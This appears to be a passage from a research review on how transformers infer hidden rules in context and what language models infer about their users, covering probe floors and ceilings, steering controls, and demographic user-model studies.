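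With 256 training rules, the six-layer network learned to handle new rules but lost the ability as training continued, probably because memorisation eventually replaced the general method. Yan and colleagues' Markov networks also shifted towards retrieval with more training. After about three times as much training, it took more than twice as many tables to move them away from it.

He and colleagues also identified two methods that the networks seem to use for new rules. The first, ratio matching, works only if the question is a multiple of an example in the context. Suppose a and b are both 6, and the context shows that (1, 2) gives 18. The question (3, 6) is three times that example, so the network can multiply 18 by 3 to get 54, which leaves a remainder of 25 when divided by 29. The second method, modular regression, combines examples. If the context also shows that (2, 1) gives 18, the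 network can answer (3, 3) by adding the two results to get 36, which leaves a remainder of 7. Two-layer networks mostly used ratio matching. Four-layer networks started with it and moved to modular regression as the examples accumulated.

Neither method involves solving for a and b, so a network can answer as though it had found these hidden numbers when it has only rescaled and added earlier answers. He et al. leave open which of their findings apply to realistic language models.

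### Separate directions for familiar and new rules

The dice network represents evidence about familiar dice as a point in a plane, inside a triangle with one corner per die. Two numbers fix a point in a plane, but a new die has five free probabilities, since the six must add up to one. Encoding five independent numbers in two would require the later layers to respond to minute differences in position. Yan and colleagues prove more generally that a network must use hidden states outside the plane if it predicts well on sufficiently varied new tasks and its later layers respond smoothly.

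The proof doesn't show which directions the network uses instead. In networks trained on many tasks, the hidden states for new tasks were nearly perpendicular to the plane. This is weak evidence by itself, because two random directions in a 128-dimensional space are usually nearly perpendicular. Yan and colleagues therefore followed a Markov network through training. At first, the directions that mattered most for predictions on new tables overlapped with the plane five to nine times as much as expected by chance. The overlap fell to the chance level as the network learned to handle new tables, so training produced the separation.

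The strongest evidence comes from two interventions. One suppresses the part of the hidden state that lies in the plane. The other suppresses a few directions perpendicular to the plane, found by optimising for the most damage to predictions on the rarer training tasks. Damage is measured as a percentage of the in-context gain, which is how much the context normally improves the network's predictions.

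| In-context gain lost | Dice | Markov chains | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plane suppressed, familiar tasks | 211% | 132% | 84% |
| Plane suppressed, new tasks | 12% | 13% | −1% |
| Perpendicular directions suppressed, familiar tasks | 4% | 2% | 3% |
| Perpendicular directions suppressed, new tasks | 96% | 100% | 85% |
| Random perpendicular directions suppressed, new tasks | 3% | 3% | 2% |

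Each intervention destroys one ability and leaves the other almost intact, a pattern known as a double dissociation. The contrast replicated with new random seeds for dice and Markov chains.

A loss of 211% is possible because the interventions subtract between 1.5 and 2.5 times the component, which reverses its sign instead of just removing it. A hidden state near the corner for die 1 ends up on the opposite side of the triangle, where it counts as evidence against die 1. The later layers then receive wrong information, which can be worse than none. The percentages are therefore poor estimates of how much each part contributes. The contrast between them is clear, but it applies only to the middle layers. In the earliest layers, familiar and new tasks share much of the computation, and in the last layers both feed into the same prediction.

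The perpendicular directions mostly hold the running statistics that the second ideal predictor needs. By the last layer of the dice network, the frequencies of the faces so far explain 88% of the variance along these directions. In the Markov network, the frequencies of the symbols that have followed the current one explain about 75%. In the regression network, the directions instead track the predicted answer for the current input, and the estimated weights explain almost none of the variance. The optimiser selected only two directions in this network, too few to represent six weights, so the network may hold the weights elsewhere.

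The plane still carries information about the rule when the rule is new. In the Markov network, the statistics of a new table explain 49% of the variance in the hidden state's position within the plane, compared with 5% of the variance along random directions perpendicular to it. The position shows which familiar tables the new one resembles, even though the network's predictions for the new table depend mainly on other directions.

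### Familiar evidence in a new combination

A model can also meet a new case of a familiar rule. In *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes*, Mohammadpour and Franke (2026) trained 45 transformers, each with 4,051 weights, on groups of three symbols. One symbol gives the value of a cause, plus or minus. The other two give the values of its effects, which are like two symptoms of an illness. Each effect matches the cause with probability p. The symbols come in random order, so the network sometimes reads both effects first and has to predict the cause.

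The symbols came in three families, with p equal to 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. In one family, the researchers never trained the network to predict the cause after both effects. The network still learned the rest of that family, including how to predict the cause from one effect. For the missing case, it had to combine two pieces of evidence as it did in the other families. If p is 0.8, one "plus" effect makes the odds of a "plus" cause 4 to 1, two make them 16 to 1, and one effect of each kind leaves them even.

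The networks partly succeeded. Their error on the withheld case was about ten times their overall error but far below that of a random baseline. Their odds were about right after one effect in that family but too low after two matching effects.

The mechanism explains both the success and the shortfall. Attention roughly averages the vectors for the two effects, so two pluses give a plus, and a plus and a minus cancel out. The coordinate therefore has only three values and is the same after one plus as after two. The extra confidence after two pluses comes from the final normalisation step, which divides the hidden state by its size. The parts of the vectors that identify the two effects partly cancel when averaged, which makes the hidden state smaller than it is after one effect. Dividing by this smaller size magnifies the plus. In the withheld case, the hidden state shrank only 67% as much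 as in the other families, so the odds rose too little.

Mohammadpour and Franke then pushed the coordinate towards plus or minus. The predictions for the cause and the upcoming effect shifted together, approximately as Bayes' rule requires. This is good evidence that the networks apply a shared method to all three families, but it isn't evidence that they can estimate an unfamiliar p, because they had already learned the value for each family in training.

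### Rules that don't reduce to one vector

Yan and colleagues built a bracket language in which each sequence has a string of 20 balanced brackets hidden among random symbols. This string is the latent parameter. To predict the next bracket, a model must know the string and how much of it has already appeared.

The full list of brackets so far left only about 3% of the variance in the hidden states unexplained. The number of brackets still open, a natural summary of the progress so far, left between 58% and 84% unexplained, depending on the layer. A small classifier could distinguish all 35 possible openings of seven brackets with 98.6% accuracy from a two-dimensional projection of the hidden state. The network therefore keeps the whole prefix, which no fixed vector for the string can replace.

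Long memory alone doesn't cause this. Yan and colleagues also trained networks on chains in which each symbol depends on up to ten earlier ones, and the vectors for the rules reappeared once the analysis included enough recent symbols. For chains with a memory of five, grouping hidden states by rule and current symbol left 77% of the variance unexplained, while grouping by rule and the last five symbols left 2%. An analysis with too short a window could easily make an orderly representation look disorderly. The bracket language differs because no window of fixed length is enough.

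*In-Context Algebra* (Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) made the hidden rule harder to store by changing what the symbols mean in every sequence. Each sequence lists products in a finite group, a set of elements in which any two combine to give a third, as in addition on a clock face. Sixteen symbols stand for the elements and are randomly reassigned for each sequence, so knowing a symbol's meaning in one sequence doesn't help predict its meaning in the next. A four-layer transformer learned to complete the products almost perfectly, even for eight-element groups that were absent from its training.

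Todd and colleagues explain this performance as the work of several separate mechanisms:

- **Copying.** One attention head finds an earlier statement of the same product and copies the answer. If there is none, it uses the product in reverse order, which gives the wrong answer in groups where order matters.
- **Recognising the identity.** Every group has an identity element, which leaves any element it combines with unchanged. One head raises the scores of both symbols in the question, and the copying head lowers the score of the one that earlier products reveal to be the identity. The other symbol remains as the answer.
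- **Cancellation.** The network keeps track of which symbols belong to the same group and rules out those that cannot be the answer. In a group with the symbols p, q and r, if pp = q and pq = r, then pr must be p, because products that begin with p all have different results.

The researchers confirmed these mechanisms with interventions. For cancellation, they found one set of directions for the symbols in the group and another for those ruled out. Replacing the first set with its counterpart from another sequence changed the answer as predicted 99.8% of the time. The network was much weaker at chaining products together, with about 60% accuracy on questions designed to require it.

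Todd and colleagues wrote ordinary programs that implement these mechanisms and tested them on questions that copying could not answer. Averaged over contexts of different lengths, recognising the identity solved 28.7% of the questions, cancellation another 39.1% and chaining another 16.9%, for a total of 84.7%. The network solved 87.3%. These similar totals don't prove that the network used the corresponding mechanism on each question, especially as the network is unreliable at chaining.

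None of these mechanisms requires the network to identify the group. The hidden structure determines every answer, but the network can find most answers by applying rules that hold in all groups. A search for a vector that represents the group could therefore fail even when the network performs well on that group.

### A persona outside the familiar types

People vary more than dice, and some users and personas will be unlike any in a model's training data. Yan and colleagues looked for the same separation between familiar and new tasks in 12 pretrained language models with 0.5 billion to 8 billion weights. The familiar tasks included translating words into French and giving their opposites, and the new ones were unnatural variants, such as spelling the answer backwards.

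After 20 examples, a readout built from the vectors for five ordinary tasks always identified the right task, with an average coefficient of 0.94 to 0.96. On the variants, the largest coefficient averaged only 0.37 to 0.51. In 11 of the 12 models, the hidden states for the variants lay almost entirely outside the space spanned by the ordinary tasks. In the twelfth, Gemma-3-4B, the two kinds of task were not clearly separated.

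This resembles the result in small networks, but there are other possible explanations. Qwen2.5-7B, the only model with detailed accuracy figures, got just 33% to 73% of answers right on three such variants, so it may not have settled on a task. In most of the models, ordinary prose also fell outside the space. A poor fit therefore shows that the chosen types don't describe the hidden state, but it doesn't show that the model has worked out something new.

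Some readouts don't show how poor the fit is. Yan and colleagues described personas as combinations of a psychopath, a science enthusiast and an agreeable person, and required the three coefficients to sum to one, so any fourth character would also be described as a combination of these three. Even for a persona on the list, the coefficients can look more informative than they are. After four statements typical of a psychopath, the psychopath coefficient was 0.50, but the three types together explained only 5% of the variance in the hidden states. After 128 statements, the coefficient was 0.95 and the three types explained 72% of the variance.

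The same problem would affect a readout that sorts users into categories such as students, nurses and engineers. It might classify a retired sailor as mostly an engineer, and the resemblance could be real, just as a new Markov table does resemble some familiar ones. But if language models work like the small networks, what the model has inferred about this particular sailor would lie mainly in directions that the readout does not measure.

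## Readable, inferred and used: what a probe can show

Suppose a better readout identifies the retired sailor as a sailor. This result could support any of three claims. The weakest is that his occupation is *readable*, meaning that a probe can predict it from the model's hidden states. A stronger claim is that the model *inferred* it, meaning that its hidden states contain more information about his occupation than simple features of his messages do. If he wrote "when I was a sailor", a probe could succeed just by detecting the word "sailor". The strongest claim is that the model *used* the information, meaning that its reply would have changed if its hidden states had encoded another occupation.

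A probe can read a quantity from a model's hidden states without showing that the model inferred it. Othello-GPT is a small transformer trained to predict moves in the board game Othello, where a move can flip the opponent's discs to the other colour. In Garg's reanalysis, a linear probe on its hidden states correctly classified squares as black, white or empty 74% of the time. But a predictor based on who had placed each disc, ignoring all flips, was right 80% of the time. The probe's score is therefore no evidence that the network keeps track of flips.

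A network can also compute something without appearing to use it. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) trained small transformers on balanced brackets. Probes could read the number of open brackets, which has to be computed from the sequence because the current bracket doesn't reveal it. Yet removing the directions the probes relied on had almost no effect on the networks' behaviour. The later layers may not use this count, or they may get the same information from somewhere else. In Yan and colleagues' bracket language, for example, the hidden state kept the whole sequence of brackets so far, from which a network could recount the open ones.

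### Floor, ceiling and headroom

Garg measures inference with a task in which the best possible estimate of the hidden quantity is known. The task is meta-analysis, in which researchers combine several studies of the same question, such as how well a drug works. The studies' results differ for two reasons. Each study has sampling error, and it reports the variance of that error, σ². The true effect also varies between studies, perhaps because their patients differ, but no study reports the variance of the true effects, τ².

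Garg generates artificial examples with 32 studies each, as follows:

1. Draw the overall effect μ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and draw τ² evenly from the range 0 to 0.5.
2. Give each study its own true effect, which varies around μ with variance τ².
3. Add sampling error with variance σᵢ² to get the study's reported result, xᵢ.
4. Give a transformer xᵢ and the logarithm of σᵢ² for every study, and train it to predict μ.

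If τ² were known, the best estimate of μ would be

Σ wᵢxᵢ / (Σ wᵢ + 1), where wᵢ = 1 / (σᵢ² + τ²)

More precise studies get more weight, and the 1 in the denominator comes from the prior, which pulls the estimate towards zero. Suppose one study reports an effect of 1 with a sampling variance of 0.1, and another reports 0 with a sampling variance of 1. If τ² is 0, their weights are 10 and 1, and the estimate is 10/12, or 0.83. If τ² is 0.5, the weights are 1.67 and 0.67, and the estimate is 0.50. A good predictor must therefore account for τ², and the only evidence about it is how much more the results vary than sampling error would explain.

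The largest transformer, with about 794,000 weights, made errors only 3% larger than those of a predictor that knows the true τ². A probe on its hidden states predicted τ² with an R² of 0.64, which means that it explained 64% of the variance. To judge whether that is a high score, Garg compares it with two reference points. The *floor* is the highest R² that anyone could reach from a chosen set of simple features. The *ceiling* is the highest R² that anyone could reach from the whole input. The gap between them is the *headroom*, and the share of it that the probe recovers is

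U = (R² − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

A U of 0 means the probe does no better than the simple features, and a U of 1 means it does as well as the whole input allows.

Here the simple features are the sampling variances. Garg draws τ² independently of them, so they can't help predict it and the floor is 0. The ceiling is 0.76 because even an ideal reader of 32 studies would remain somewhat uncertain about τ². The probe therefore recovers 0.64/0.76, or 84%, of the headroom.

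Garg then tested the network on much noisier studies, in which sampling error made up 71% of a typical study's total variance, up from 31%. The network's prediction error rose twelvefold and the probe's R² fell to 0.34, but the ceiling had fallen to 0.40, so the probe still recovered 85% of the headroom. Subtracting the floor alone would have made it look as though the network had largely lost its estimate of τ², because the floor was 0 in both cases.

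| Quantity | Studies | Probe R² | Floor | Ceiling | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ² | As in training | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| τ² | Noisier | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| Log of total weight, Σ wᵢ | As in training | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Log of total weight, Σ wᵢ | Noisier | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.47 | 0.82 |

The network's error nevertheless rose from 1.03 to 2.08 times that of the predictor that knows τ². Some of this increase is unavoidable, because τ² is harder to estimate from noisy studies. But Garg did not calculate the lowest error possible without knowing τ², so it is unclear whether the later layers also made poorer use of the estimate.

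### How headroom disappears

Headroom can also vanish when the target barely depends on the hidden variable, which Garg calls weak target sensitivity. The total weight in the table depends on both the sampling variances and τ². For a study with a sampling variance of 10, raising τ² from 0 to 0.5 lowers its weight only from 0.100 to 0.095. If every study were like this, the sampling variances alone would almost determine the total weight. The floor would rise towards the ceiling, and a probe could score highly on a network that had inferred nothing about τ².

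The other cause is weak identification, in which the input stops revealing the hidden variable. If a study's total variance doubles, it provides only about a quarter as much information about τ². The ceiling then falls towards the floor, and even a perfect network would get a low probe score. Both causes were present in the noisier studies, but weak identification had the larger effect. For the total weight, the floor rose by only 0.08 while the ceiling fell by 0.35. Garg also varied the two causes separately in simulated gene data, and either one alone removed nearly all the headroom.

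A probe for a user's age might do worse on short messages only because they contain fewer clues. A probe for the right reading level for a reply could succeed without the model having estimated anyone's age, if every user stated the level they wanted.

### Choosing a floor for real text

Nobody can calculate the ceiling for most questions about real text. In reanalysing published probes of language models, Garg therefore set the ceiling to 1, the highest possible value, which makes U too low. The floor is also an estimate. A better predictor using the same simple features might raise it, so U can also be too high and is best treated as approximate.

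Probe results also depend on which simple features the baseline includes. A nonlinear probe of Othello-GPT identified the contents of squares with 89% accuracy. This closed 72% of the gap between perfect accuracy and a baseline that used the move number and the square's position, but only 45% of the gap when the baseline also used who had placed each disc. The second baseline better tests whether the network tracks flips, because it already includes everything about the discs except the flips.

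A low probe score can also mislead. When Garg labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move or the opponent, instead of by colour, a linear probe reached 99% accuracy. The floor for these labels was 81%, so the probe closed 92% of the gap between the floor and perfect accuracy. The network does track flips, but it represents the discs relative to whose turn it is, so the probe for black and white scored low.

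Researchers can reduce how much a probe gains from surface clues by testing it on data where those clues no longer work. In two sets of true and false statements comparing numbers, the wording alone was enough to classify 97% to 99% of statements correctly, so a probe's accuracy within those sets is weak evidence that the model represents truth. But probes trained on them also classified statements about Spanish–English translations with 97% accuracy, while a classifier trained only on the wording scored 49%, no better than chance. This result is much stronger evidence. Published probes of user attributes have yet to pass such a test, since wording alone predicts the attributes about as well as the probes do.

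### Having the right estimate and using it well

Floors and ceilings can't show whether a model uses what it has inferred. Mittal, Elmoznino and colleagues (2024) examined a related question in *Does learning the right latent variables necessarily improve in-context learning?* They suspected that transformers generalise poorly because the models compare a new question directly with earlier examples and never work out the underlying rule. To prevent this direct comparison, the researchers split the model in two. One network compressed the examples into a short vector, and a second received only that vector and the new question, so all information about the rule had to pass through this bottleneck.

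In most tasks, a linear probe could recover the latent parameter from the bottleneck vector, and far more accurately than from the raw examples, so the bottleneck did capture the rule. Yet the models with the bottleneck predicted no better than standard transformers. Both did well on questions like those in training. When Mittal and colleagues tested regression on inputs spread three times as widely as in training, all the models did much worse, though the standard transformer did slightly better than the others. In classification and in puzzles with new combinations of familiar parts, all the models did about equally well.

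The problem was in the second network. Training the bottleneck to match the true parameter more closely barely helped, but replacing the second network with the correct formula greatly improved predictions on new data and effectively solved most of the tasks. For linear regression, that formula multiplies the inputs by the inferred weights and adds up the results. The second network had presumably learned an approximation that worked only for inputs of the usual size. The main task that the replacement didn't solve was one whose hidden parameters were all the weights of a small neural network, which were probably too hard to infer from the examples.

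These models did use the latent parameter. Altering the vector to represent a different rule changed the predictions to fit that rule. A model can therefore infer the right value and base its answer on it, yet still answer badly when the question is unfamiliar. The same search found nothing comparable to alter in the standard transformer. Yan and colleagues' interventions on dice and Markov chains show that such a search can succeed, although their tasks involved a choice among just three familiar rules.

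Later work found some benefits from a compact representation of the rule. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, kept the standard transformer but changed its training. They copied a hidden state from a run with examples into a run with only a question, and trained the network to answer correctly from that state. These networks did as well as ordinary ones or better on several kinds of altered prompts, with an especially clear gain when the rule changed partway through the context. In linear regression, though, the networks did worse on enlarged inputs and weights. This agrees with the result from Mittal and colleagues, who also tested regression on unusually large inputs.

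The variety of the training data also matters, as it did in Yan and colleagues' Markov networks. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) found that a compact code for Markov chains generalised poorly when training included only a few chains, even when the code was large enough to hold every transition probability. A bottleneck makes a network summarise its context, but the network may learn to record only which rule from training applies.

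### Interventions and their controls

Interventions can test whether a model uses a property because they change the hidden state while the text stays the same. Any change in the output must then come from how the later layers respond. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) distinguishes two such tests. Removing the information tests whether the model's behaviour depends on it, while patching in the corresponding part of the hidden state from another input tests whether that part is enough to produce the behaviour.

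Either test can succeed for the wrong reason. Removing anything from a hidden state may damage a model, and *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) shows how much. BERT, an older language model that fills in missing words, scored 57.0 before any removal. Removing a linguistic property with an older method lowered the score to 17.0, but removing random directions with the same method lowered it even further, to 9.2. With a more precise method, the score was 44.6 after removing the property and 56.7 after removing random directions. Only the results from the more precise method support the claim that BERT uses the property.

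Steering has the same problem. Suppose researchers push a model's hidden state towards "sailor" and it gives shorter, blunter replies. They might conclude that the model adapts its style to sailors, when any push of that strength would have had the same effect. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) uses three kinds of control vector to rule out such explanations:

- A random vector of the same length tests whether the size of the push explains the effect.
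- A vector computed from the same examples with their labels shuffled tests whether the examples or the method of computing the vector explain it.
- A vector that disrupts the output on unrelated prompts just as much tests whether general disruption explains it. This is an off-target control.

Across 109 settings, the real vectors shifted behaviour in the intended direction by an average of 0.124, while all three controls had effects close to zero. The effect therefore depended on the particular directions used, though other directions might encode the same behaviour.

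Some steering vectors have no more effect than random ones. *Translating Inference-Time Control to Radiology Vision-Language Models* (2026) steered models that look for pneumonia in chest X-rays. In several cases, the vectors chosen to steer the models changed their scores no more than 20 random vectors did.

Even a steering vector with a much larger effect than random vectors may not change the trait it is named after. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026), steering vectors had an average effect of 4.94 on a standardised scale relative to random vectors. Reversing how the answer options were encoded reduced the average effect to zero. A vector that changed only the model's underlying disposition should have worked with either encoding, so part of the original effect probably came from the answer format.

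An intervention with no effect can be equally hard to interpret. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) tried to steer a language model's reasoning towards a different final answer. The researchers first tested the method at the point where the model writes its answer, where it should have been most likely to work. It changed none of 400 answers, so they drew no conclusion about whether the model used the information they had probed. Without this test, the failure to steer the model could easily have looked like evidence that the model didn't use that information.

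### Checks for a claim that a model has inferred something

A claim that a model has inferred a user's occupation, or any other latent parameter, is more convincing if the researchers:

- choose the target and the simple features before they see any probe scores;
- report the floor next to the probe score, and try several sets of simple features;
- estimate the ceiling, or say that it is unknown;
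- test the probe on data where the surface clues from its training no longer work.

To claim that the model also uses the inference, they should:

- predict how an intervention will change the output, then test the prediction with more than one answer format;
- compare the result with random, shuffled-label and off-target controls;
- confirm that the method can change an output at all before they interpret a lack of effect.

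## What a language model infers about its user

A user model is the set of beliefs, right or wrong, that a language model holds about its user. If a man tells a chatbot his gender and then asks for advice about clothing design, and the language model starts treating him as a woman, its user model contains a false belief.

The difference matters when researchers score a probe. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* stresses that a belief has no ground truth outside the model. A probe that reads "woman" in the example correctly reports the model's belief, but researchers who label their data with facts would count it as an error because the user is a man. Conversely, a probe might get the man's gender right from clues in the hidden states that the model never turned into a belief. Most studies of user models have nevertheless used facts as labels, usually facts about invented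 users.

### The first probes and a text-only rival

Much of this research builds on 2024 work by Yida Chen and colleagues at Harvard University. They trained linear probes on Llama-2-Chat-13B, Meta's chatbot model, to read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. Real conversations with users of known demographics were scarce, so they had GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat role-play users with given attributes to generate 2,900 to 4,500 conversations per attribute. They also built a dashboard that let people see and change the model's estimates during a chat.

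Each attribute had two probes. The reading probe used the hidden state after an added prompt that asked the model about the user. The control probe used the hidden state at the end of the user's message, and its weights also gave the steering direction. Garg compared both probes with a classifier that used no language model, only the frequencies of words, word pairs and short character strings in the conversation.

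| Attribute | Always guessing the most common class | Text-only classifier | Reading probe | Control probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Gender | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Education | 0.33 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.33 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

The reading probes do no better than the text-only classifier, within its margin of error, and the control probes do slightly worse. The classifier is so accurate that a probe has almost no room to show that the model had inferred anything. It still scored 0.91 to 0.98 when given only the user's messages. Some of the clues it used were patterns specific to the language model that wrote the conversations. When Garg trained the classifier on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested it on Llama-2-Chat's, its accuracy fell to 0.88 for age, 0.76 for gender and 0.90 for socioeconomic status.

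The accuracies don't show whether Llama-2-Chat has a user model, and Garg doesn't conclude that it lacks one. The role-played users were meant to display their attributes, so the hidden states would contain readable clues whether or not the model drew any conclusions from them. A better test would use conversations whose clues take some knowledge of the world to interpret. For example, a user who remembers watching the first moon landing on television must be fairly old, but a classifier that counts words would miss this unless its training data happened to link moon landings to age.

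### From probes to interventions

In a later study, *What Kind of User Are You?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) used causal mediation analysis to split the path from a user's attributes to the chatbot's reply into two steps. For the first step, they measured how attributes in the text change the hidden states, partly by deleting single words from a message and recording how the probe's prediction changed. For the second, they left the text unchanged, pushed the hidden states along the probe's direction, and observed how the reply changed.

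The researchers repeated the second step for 120 requests. Editing the user model had the same effects on the replies as stating the information in the context. The effects were also gradual. As they raised the model's estimate of a user's socioeconomic status, the prices of the items it suggested rose.

Surface clues can't explain the change in prices, but the direction may represent more than the user's wealth. If the role-played rich users often talked about luxury goods, the direction that separates them from poor users partly represents luxury, and pushing along it could raise prices without changing any belief about the user. The researchers also choose how hard to push, so the result doesn't show how much a user's status affects prices in an ordinary chat.

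In the same study, probes trained on the synthetic conversations identified the self-reported gender of real Reddit users from their comments with 89.5% accuracy, without further training. This partly answers Garg's objection, because the Reddit users were not told to display their gender and the probes could not rely on GPT-3.5's writing habits. The result would be much stronger if a text-only classifier trained on the same conversations did clearly worse on the same comments.

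### Miso soup and other stereotyped cues

In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) separated explicit statements about a user's group from indirect cues. They built 14,000 conversations from templates, covering 13 groups defined by age, gender, race or socioeconomic status. Each conversation began with an introduction that either stated the user's group or gave no information. In the next six rounds, the user asked about foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits. These items were either neutral, such as bread, or stereotypically associated with a group, such as miso soup with Asian users. They ran the conversations through three models with 7 to 9 billion weights: Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2.

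The probes were trained only on the introductions, with "no information" as one of the possible answers. This avoids much of the problem that Garg found. A text-only classifier trained on sentences like "I am a 16-year-old" would learn nothing about miso soup, so if a mention of miso soup changes the probe's output, the link must come from the language model.

In Gemma, the probe classified users as Asian in 7.4% of conversations with neutral items and in 98.8% of those with stereotypically Asian items. In Llama, the share rose from zero to 24.6% by the end of the conversation. Yet when the user asked directly, "What is my race?", the answers hardly changed, and at most 2% named the stereotyped group across all models and groups. Indirect requests revealed more. When asked for a story about a festival "from my culture" after a conversation with stereotypically Asian items, Llama wrote about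 Korean street food and K-pop. Asking a chatbot what it has inferred can therefore miss inferences that affect its other answers.

Explicitly stating an identity reduced the influence of stereotypes but didn't always remove it. When users introduced themselves as white or non-binary and then mentioned items associated with another group, Gemma's probe predicted the stereotyped group more often than the stated one. The same happened when users from other groups mentioned stereotypically Asian or Hispanic items. In these cases, the probe predicted the stereotyped group in 56% to 74% of conversations and the stated group in 24% to 39%. Llama was more stable, but its probe still predicted the wrong gender in up to 38.6% of conversations.

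Steering corrected some of these errors. When the researchers pushed the hidden states towards the stated group, that group became the model's most probable answer in more than 77% of conversations. But pushing towards "no information" made the models' answers to indirect requests mention the stereotyped group even more often. That direction was learned from introductions that merely omit a fact, so it may not correspond to anything like withholding judgement.

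Oddly, the age probes for Llama and Gemma shifted towards predicting "child" in neutral conversations, where nothing pointed to any age group. The models may have sensibly inferred that the user was a child, since adults seldom ask where to get some water. Or the probes, which were trained only on introductions, may have been inaccurate in later rounds. The hidden states alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

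### Names, jobs and sports

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*, used a similar design with four models of 1 billion to 24 billion weights. They trained probes for gender, race and class on 2,500 prompts in which users explicitly described themselves. Each prompt also mentioned someone with different attributes, such as a rich neighbour of a poor user, so that the probes would learn to detect the user's attributes rather than any attribute in the text.

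The researchers then replaced the statements with indirect cues. In Magistral, the largest of the four models, the probe almost perfectly separated typically male from typically female first names, with an AUC of 0.989. (AUC is the chance that the probe ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, so guessing would score 0.5.) For surnames most common among Black versus White Americans, the AUC was 0.984.

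When a user mentioned an occupation, the probe's gender reading tended to be more female the higher the share of women in that occupation in the United States. The rank correlations were 0.87 for Qwen3, 0.82 for GPT-OSS and 0.79 for Magistral. The class readings followed hourly wages less closely, with correlations of 0.70 for GPT-OSS, 0.43 for Magistral and 0.40 for Qwen3. OLMo's training data are public, so Bouchaud and Ramaciotti could also compare its gender readings with the share of women among people with each occupation in that text, and they found a correlation of 0.80.

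An ideal reader would use workforce statistics similarly. If a user is a nurse and most nurses are women, the user is probably a woman. But the word "nurse" has female associations wherever it appears, and a probe could pick up these associations even if the model had formed no belief about the user. The training prompts that mention rich neighbours control for this problem only when a trait is stated explicitly. A further control would compare "I am a nurse" with "my neighbour is a nurse", because the two sentences should affect a model of the user very differently.

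### Belief Self-Distillation

All these probes learned from facts that somebody stated or acted out. Belief Self-Distillation instead takes its labels from the language model. It uses two copies of the model, a teacher and a student, and leaves the weights of both unchanged. The procedure has four steps:

1. The model reads a conversation and answers multiple-choice questions about 13 attributes of the user, such as income and education. The researchers vary the wording, rotate the order of the options and average the resulting probabilities. These averages are the model's beliefs.
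2. The teacher reads only the conversation. A matrix A compresses its hidden state h at the last token, which has 4,096 numbers, into a user vector of 128 numbers, v = Ah.
3. The student receives only a question about the user. A second matrix, B, expands the user vector and adds it to the student's hidden state, which becomes h + Bv.
4. Training adjusts A and B until the student's answers match the beliefs from the first step as closely as possible.

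The student never receives the conversation, so if the conversation suggests that the user has a low income, the student can get this information only from the 128 numbers. The user vector therefore has to contain what the model needs to answer the questions, and B has to put it where the student can use it.

The researchers trained the matrices on about 50,000 conversations and tested them on 7,000 others. Roughly half were real chats from the WildChat collection, and the rest were adversarial prompts. To test reading, they trained linear probes to predict the model's most probable answer for each attribute. They scored the probes by macro-F1, which gives rare and common answers equal weight and has a maximum of 1. For Llama-3.1-8B, the probes scored 0.67 on the user vector, 0.70 on the full hidden state and 0.32 on random vectors, so compressing the hidden state to 128 numbers lost little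 of the information the probes needed.

To test writing, they computed the difference between the average user vectors for two values of an attribute, such as "male" and "female", and added it to the model's hidden state through B. They counted how many of the model's answers about that attribute flipped. For comparison, they also steered with random vectors and with the ordinary method, which computes the difference directly from the full hidden states.

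| Model | Answers flipped with the user vector | With ordinary steering | With random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78% | 21% | 13% |
| Qwen3-8B | 51% | 38% | 27% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 44% | 21% | 15% |

The comparison favors the user vector because B was trained to change answers to multiple-choice questions about the user, and the test counts changes in answers to such questions. Ordinary steering was not trained this way. The 78% shows that the method can change Llama's answers about its user, but not whether Llama uses the same information when it replies to the user. Changes in other kinds of output are better evidence of that. In some examples, editing the vector changed the protagonist of a story or the choice of a film, and editing the inferred intent changed how often Llama refused harmful requests.

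Editing one attribute in Llama also flipped, on average, 37% of its answers about the other twelve. Answers about the edited attribute flipped about twice as often, so the edits were selective but imprecise. Someone who raised a user's inferred income on a dashboard might unknowingly change the inferred education and politics too.

### Explicit cues and natural conversations

Belief Self-Distillation also tests the earlier methods. To represent the approach of Neplenbroek and colleagues, the researchers trained probes on 15,000 artificial messages. Each message contained a greeting and an unrelated task, and most also included a statement such as "I don't have much money". For Llama, the probes scored 0.99 on similar messages but 0.43 on natural conversations, where the labels were the model's own multiple-choice answers and chance is about 0.34. The scores fell from 0.98 to 0.39 for Qwen3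 and from 0.98 to 0.40 for OLMo-3.

Probes trained on the natural conversations transferred far better to the other kind of text. For Llama, they scored 0.70 on natural conversations and 0.72 on the artificial messages. For Qwen3, the score fell from 0.72 to 0.58. The researchers conclude that a model may represent a stated attribute differently from one it infers from conversation.

The fall to 0.43 may exaggerate the difference. By AUC, which ignores where a probe puts the boundary between classes, the explicit-cue probes for Llama still scored 0.66 on natural conversations, well above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Some of what they learned transfers, but they put the boundaries in the wrong places. The labels are also imperfect, because the multiple-choice questions had no "don't know" option. A model that had inferred nothing about a user's politics still had to favour one of the options,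 and for many attributes its answers were far from certain. Even so, a high score on explicit statements is poor evidence that a probe will work on real users.

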